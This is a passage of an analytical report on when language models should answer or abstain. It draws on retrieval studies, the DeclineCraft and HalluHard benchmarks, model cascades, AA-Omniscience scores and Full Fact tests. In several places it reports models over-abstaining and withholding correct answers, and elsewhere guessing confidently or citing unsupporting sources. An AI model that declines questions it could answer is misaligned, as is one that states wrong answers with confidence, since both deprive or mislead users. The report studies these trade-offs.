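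*When to Retrieve* (2024) trains a model called Adapt-LLM with a method much like the one for "I don't know" labels. The base model first tries each training question without documents, to show which ones it can answer from memory. It is then trained to answer those directly and to request a search for the rest. Other training examples include a passage with the question, so that the model also learns to answer from retrieved text.

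The paper compares this with Llama 2 models that never search or always search. The cells show the percentage of PopQA questions answered correctly.

| Training questions | Never search | Always search | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| SQuAD | 21.2 | 36.6 | 38.2 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from searching. Letting the model choose when to search adds only 0.9 to 1.6 points over always searching, so the main reason to train it to choose would be to reduce searches. On PopQA, a model that searched exactly when its memory would fail would still search for about 79% of the questions, because the model that never searches gets only about 21% right. The reduction could be much larger on questions the model mostly knows.

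A mistaken label does less damage here than in abstention training. If the model can answer a question correctly eight times out of ten but learns to search for the answer instead, the user waits a little longer and will probably still get it.

The model must notice that it needs a search, and it may not do so on obscure subjects. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models 350 short questions about very obscure or invented things. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for invented titles and real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the invented titles and make up details about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a little-known paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, while an invented one leaves none. If so, a system that searches only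 when the model would otherwise abstain will skip many of the searches it most needs.

### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

A search can return passages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a deployed system can apply it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled cases.

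The text a model is given often doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. This was true for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which require combining several facts. The models in the study, all from 2024, tended to answer such questions wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when the questions required several steps.

Retrieval also made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. For GPT-4o the rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. They may be right, but retrieval also supplies answers the models didn't have, which accounts for some of the fall. The wrong answers the models gave when the text was insufficient are better evidence of misplaced confidence.

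Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The stronger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset. At 62%, a model is wrong at most 38% of the time, so abstaining would lose at least 1.6 correct answers for every error avoided. At 35%, the loss could be as low as about half a correct answer per error avoided.

Joren and colleagues attribute most of these right answers to facts the model had learned in training, and others to luck, particularly on yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the passages supply one part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. One example is the question of who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe this as a video game and include the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game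 belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

The researchers therefore use sufficiency as one of two signals. A small statistical model combines it with the language model's own confidence to predict whether an answer is wrong, and the system withholds answers when the predicted risk is too high. Adding sufficiency raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's attempted answers on HotpotQA by more than five points over confidence alone, at about 70% coverage. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence score may already have captured most of what could be predicted.

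They also fine-tuned open models on data in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. For Mistral, this could make the model abstain more often but give fewer correct answers, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### One round of search or several

*DeclineCraft*, the Minecraft benchmark, measures the effect of retrieval separately for questions the old wiki can answer and those it can't. The researchers tested 27 models, some with thinking both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered without passages, with five passages from one search, and with the option of requesting up to two further searches. The table shows averages over the configurations.

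| Percent | No search | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correctly declined | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: premise denied | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answer Accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

One round of search improved every row. The rate of correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and fell significantly in none, and the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. Abstention training usually improves one of these and worsens the other, but a search can improve both because it gives the model new information. Llama 3.3 70B invented a value for copper horse armor when it had no retrieved passages but abstained when it had them, probably because a list of the older kinds makes it easier to see that copper is missing.

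This does not necessarily contradict the finding that retrieval makes models abstain less, because the two studies count different things. Joren and colleagues report abstention on questions that all have an answer, so a fall can be an improvement. *DeclineCraft* counts correct abstentions only on questions that the old wiki can't answer and that, as far as the researchers could establish, the model can't answer from memory.

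Further search rounds undid part of the gain. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while Answer Accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. There was little accuracy left to gain because the first search had already found the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. Over the benchmark's 1,000 questions, the extra rounds add about six right answers and lose about 30 correct abstentions. If losing a correct abstention does as much harm as gaining a right answer does good, the extra rounds help overall only when fewer than about 7% of users' questions are unanswerable. For GPT-5 mini, which gained 3.0 points of accuracy and lost 17.6 points of correct abstention, the threshold is about 15%.

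The extra text itself seems to be part of the problem. Among 11 models also tested with ten passages from a single search, average correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with repeated searches. Improving the search by rewriting the query and reordering the results by relevance also lowered correct abstention, from 54.7% to 49.8% across 12 models, while accuracy rose by 1.3 points. All 12 models moved in that direction, although few of the changes were significant for individual models.

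A likely reason is that more passages, or more relevant ones, give the model more material to build a wrong answer from. When asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The prompt may also contribute, because it has the model judge whether the passages are enough to answer, but not whether it should answer at all.

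The repeated-search design borrows from Self-RAG, a method that trains a model to retrieve text and to criticize its own output. The *DeclineCraft* models received only a prompt, so a model with that training might be better at stopping its search at the right point.

### Searching for long, detailed answers

With web search, a model can correctly answer nearly all short questions like those in SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, and about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. A developer worried about abstentions on such questions would therefore gain far more from connecting the model to a search engine than from adjusting its threshold for abstaining.

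Search helps less with longer answers. *HalluHard* contains 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then opens the sources and counts a claim as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The rates below are the percentage of checked claims that were hallucinated, except for programming, where they are the percentage of replies that use a nonexistent package or function.

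| Hallucination rate, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search roughly halved the average for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Search didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Claude on programming, where the small increases could be due to chance. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

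Most of the remaining failures are claims that the cited source doesn't support. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of the claims. With search, 7.0% of Claude's claims had a faulty reference, and the cited source failed to support 29.5%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they may have cited papers without reading past the abstract.

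These rates don't show how many claims were false, because a true statement with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. They also don't measure what the model omits, so a model could improve its score by making fewer and safer claims. Fan and colleagues check up to five random claims per reply, which keeps long and short replies comparable but doesn't detect omissions.

Search can also return bad information. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4.1, had near-zero accuracy on the hardest ones. The *SEALQA* questions correspond to those with a poor source in the three-action example.

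### Passing the question to another model

If a stronger model may be able to answer a question that a small model declines, the system can send the question there. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 10, and the small model declines 30% of questions. Passing on only the declined questions costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per question, compared with 10 for sending every question to the large model. If the small model could have answered half of the questions it declined, those unnecessary refusals account for 1.5 of the 4 units, but the user still gets any of those answers that the large model can also give. The small model's wrong answers remain, because the system passes on only the questions it declines.

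Mohamadi and colleagues tested a version of this with models of the same size that differ in caution because each was trained with a different penalty for errors, L. The question goes first to the model trained at L = 10. If that model abstains, the question passes to the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn until one answers. Starting with the most cautious model makes sense because its answers are the most reliable.

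On the logic puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right on its own, so the cascade gained about four points by using about 1.2 more queries per puzzle.

A cascade can also consist of asking the same model again, as in the earlier test on the puzzles. The table compares the options on the competition mathematics problems. Some of the single-model figures are calculated from the published rates by subtraction.

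| Setup | Right | Wrong | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no penalty | 88.6% | 11.4% | 1 |
| One model, L = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 1 |
| Cascade from L = 10 to L = 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| Full cascade, ending at L = 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.58 |
| L = 1 model, asked up to 16 times | 90.3% | at most 9.7% | 1.43 |
| No-penalty model, most common of 16 answers | 91.05% | at most 8.95% | 16 |

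Mohamadi and colleagues emphasize that the full cascade comes close to the 16-answer vote with about a tenth of the queries. But the cascades score little or no better than a single well-chosen model. At L = 1, the model trained for that penalty scores about 81.4 points per hundred problems with one query per problem. The four-model cascade scores 81.7 with half a query more per problem, and the full cascade scores 80.0. On these problems, the cascades mainly provide more answers, and the operator has to keep up to five trained models available.

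The last step of the full cascade is the least useful. It turns 4.5 points of abstentions into 1.4 points of right answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Four models have already declined the problems that reach this step, so most of these problems are too hard for any of them. An operator who cares about errors should stop the cascade before the model that always answers.

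Asking the L = 1 model again did slightly better than the full cascade on these problems, with fewer queries and only one model to maintain. It also beat the cascade on the puzzles, though with up to 64 attempts allowed. No model in these experiments passes a question to one that knows more. Asking another copy of the same model may not help with a forgotten fact, because the copies have largely the same memory.

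### When abstention is still the right reply

Some facts aren't in any source the system can reach. If an old copy of the wiki doesn't mention copper horse armor, a model won't find it there however often it searches. It also can't look up a private detail that nobody has published or the result of a match that hasn't been played. For such questions, *s* is zero and looking the answer up can only lose points.

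The system usually doesn't know this before it searches, but a failed search is strong evidence. In *DeclineCraft*, 30% of the questions are unanswerable, and one search misses the passage for 9% of the answerable ones. If the system can tell that the passage is missing, the chance that the question is unanswerable rises to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.09) = 83%.

Searching the same wiki again could then help with at most one question in six. If only 5% of users' questions were unanswerable, that figure would be 37% after the same failed search, and a second search would often be worthwhile. How many times a system should search before abstaining therefore depends on how often its users ask unanswerable questions.

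Abstention is also right when the sources conflict and an error would do serious harm, as with the poor source at L = 3. If two sources give a pharmacist contradictory doses, the system helps more by quoting both and abstaining than by guessing. It can then pass the question to a person, who may be able to call the manufacturer or check a record that isn't online.

When a search fails, the system can make its abstention more useful by reporting what it checked. For example, it can tell a player that the available wiki ends on 31 March 2025 and lists no copper horse armor, and suggest looking at a newer version.

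## Where deployed models now stand between answering and abstaining

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often commercial models answer hard factual questions correctly, answer wrongly or decline. The models get no search tool or documents, so the results depend on what they can recall and how readily they guess. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version (v1.1) has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering.

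### How the benchmark grades an answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version's 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience*. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them to be hard for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "28.0" is graded as wrong, "25" as partly right, and an admission of not knowing as "not attempted". The prompt asks for only the answer and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state a penalty.

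The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the break-even rule with L = 1. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator, all the questions that the model didn't get fully right:

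wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so a model with a lower rate can still be wrong in a larger share of the answers it gives. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26% and Grok 4's was 64%. But Haiku got only 16% of all questions right and about 22% wrong, while Grok got 39% right and 39% wrong. Excluding partly right answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok's.

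A model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%. It is a very small model and probably didn't know many of the answers.

### How current models divide the questions

Any two of the three published figures (net score, accuracy and hallucination rate) give the split between right and wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results as of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the percentage of questions it got right and *w* the percentage it got wrong, then

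*c* − *w* = 54 and *w* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*),

which gives about 58.5% right and 4.5% wrong. Carbon was reportedly still unreleased at the time, so the table also includes Gemini 4 Argon and two Claude models from Anthropic.

| Percentage of all questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 to 66 | 6 to 18 | 16 to 39 |
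| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48 | 2 to 4 | at least 50 |

The ranges come from Artificial Analysis' lists of the top three models on each measure. Argon, for example, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46. This means Argon answers at most about 48% of questions correctly.

Fable answers nearly every question, and about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Carbon gives about ten fewer right answers per hundred questions than Fable but makes only about a fifth as many errors. Argon makes even fewer errors, but it leaves at least half of the questions without a full answer.

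These tendencies can change quickly from one model to the next. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's high rankings mainly to accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model has the highest accuracy, and two Google models have the lowest hallucination rates.

Google's previous generation of models came to give far fewer wrong answers within a few months. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 16, which means it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. It gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer right answer. OpenAI's two small models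 showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA in 2025.

OpenAI's larger models also give fewer wrong answers than they used to. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and about 37% wrong, based on the accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis published. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on the same version of the benchmark. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, so it got at most about 21% wrong. Astra may know more than GPT-5.5, so the drop in errors isn't necessarily due to more abstention.

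### Which model is best at each error cost

A model's score at any error cost is *c* − L*w*. Fable and Carbon score the same when

68 − 22L = 58.5 − 4.5L,

which gives L = 9.5/17.5, or about 0.54. Fable is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.6.

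| Score per hundred questions | L = 0.1 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, at most | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Argon can beat Carbon only when L is above about 4, and only if its accuracy is close to the upper limit. At L = 9, Argon would need to get at least 40% of the questions right. Always abstaining beats Fable once L passes about 3, but doesn't beat Carbon until L reaches about 13.

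If a user can't get Carbon, Opus 5.5 leads in the middle of the range instead. Fable stays ahead until L is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Opus leads from there to at least 1.1, and Argon may pass it at higher values.

These scores all come from a prompt that stated no penalty for errors. Fable might decline more questions if the prompt said that each error would lose nine points, but the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested this way still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

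Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. These weights give the developer of a model like Fable almost no reason to recover lost answers. If Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would then be a share of 31 questions it didn't get right, rather than 32. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11 points. Because the inputs are rounded, we can conclude only that the net gain is close to zero. The same improvement in Carbon would add about 0.09 points, because Carbon gives so few wrong answers that its hallucination rate would barely rise.

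### A programmer and a patient

One of the benchmark's questions asks which type of error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete "super.prop". A programmer can check an answer by running one line of code, so a wrong answer wastes a few seconds. If the model says "I don't know", the programmer might spend ten minutes reading documentation. L is perhaps 0.1 here, so a model that guesses, like Fable, is the better choice.

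Suppose a patient asks whether a supplement is safe to take with a prescribed drug. An abstention sends the patient to a pharmacist, but a wrong "yes" could put them in hospital. L could easily be 9 or more here, and at that level Fable's benchmark results are far worse than abstaining on every question. We also can't rely on patients to catch the mistake. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, because they miss signs of an error or trust the system more than themselves. The finding comes from Open Data Institute research that tested models on questions about UK government services. The institute names capital gains tax as another subject that leaves no room for inaccuracy.

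Chatbots don't seem to become more cautious with health questions. BMJ (2026) describes a test of five chatbots on a total of 250 questions about vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers judged 30% of the replies somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, and they refused only two questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). They may have been safety refusals, in which case the chatbots never abstained for lack of knowledge.

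If only the highly problematic replies count as errors, answering was better than abstaining for these chatbots as long as L was below about 4. If every problematic reply counts, the limit falls to about 1. Both limits are too low for the patient with the supplement. But many of the problematic replies probably needed a correction or a caveat, and replacing them all with "I don't know" would have lost whatever was sound in them.

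### Lost answers that an outsider can't count

None of these figures shows how many right answers a model withheld. Carbon left 37% of the questions declined or partly right. Suppose it declined all of them and would have got a quarter right. Forcing it to answer would then bring its accuracy up to Fable's 68%, but add about 28 wrong answers per hundred questions. The nine or so recovered answers count as over-abstentions, but answering the whole group would be worthwhile only if L is below one-third. The 37% could instead include a group of questions that Carbon would have got right nine times out of ten. Declining those would be a serious loss, but the published totals would be the same. Telling the two cases apart would require making the model answer the questions it declined, which Artificial Analysis doesn't do.

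The grading can also hide a useful answer. One example in the grader's instructions is a question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. A model answers that it doesn't know who proposed it but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this as not attempted, although a reader who looked up both names would soon have the answer.

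Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may also know more, so its greater caution may have led it to withhold more right answers than that small drop suggests.

Outsiders also can't tell what caused the change, because developers publish little about their training. Google might have changed a reward, the mix of training examples or the instructions the model receives. It could also be using a separate confidence estimator to withhold answers, in which case Google could recover some of those answers without retraining the model.

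The rankings may also change with the subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score on law and software, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science. A hospital choosing a model would need the health scores and preferably a test on its own questions, since the benchmark questions are harder than most of what patients ask.

### Confidence in everyday answers

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, tests chatbots on more ordinary questions. Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff hand-graded the repeated replies to 22 questions about both simple facts and contested subjects, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included accuracy, consistency over time, and whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and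 recognized that its information might be out of date.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one rule for the whole UK where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make such errors, but the examples show a kind of overconfidence that AA-Omniscience isn't designed to detect. A chatbot that states last year's benefit rate is giving an answer that used to be correct. When a figure may have changed, the chatbot should look it up or give it with a date. Similarly, a chatbot describing a rule that applies only in England should state where it applies. Training chatbots to decline such questions would remove useful answers that needed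 only a caveat.

Repeating questions daily also reveals changes that a single test misses. Artificial Analysis asks each question once because a model's overall score barely moved when Jackson and colleagues repeated the 2025 test ten times. But individual answers can change even when the overall score is stable. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who asks only once can't notice this unless the chatbot says it is unsure.
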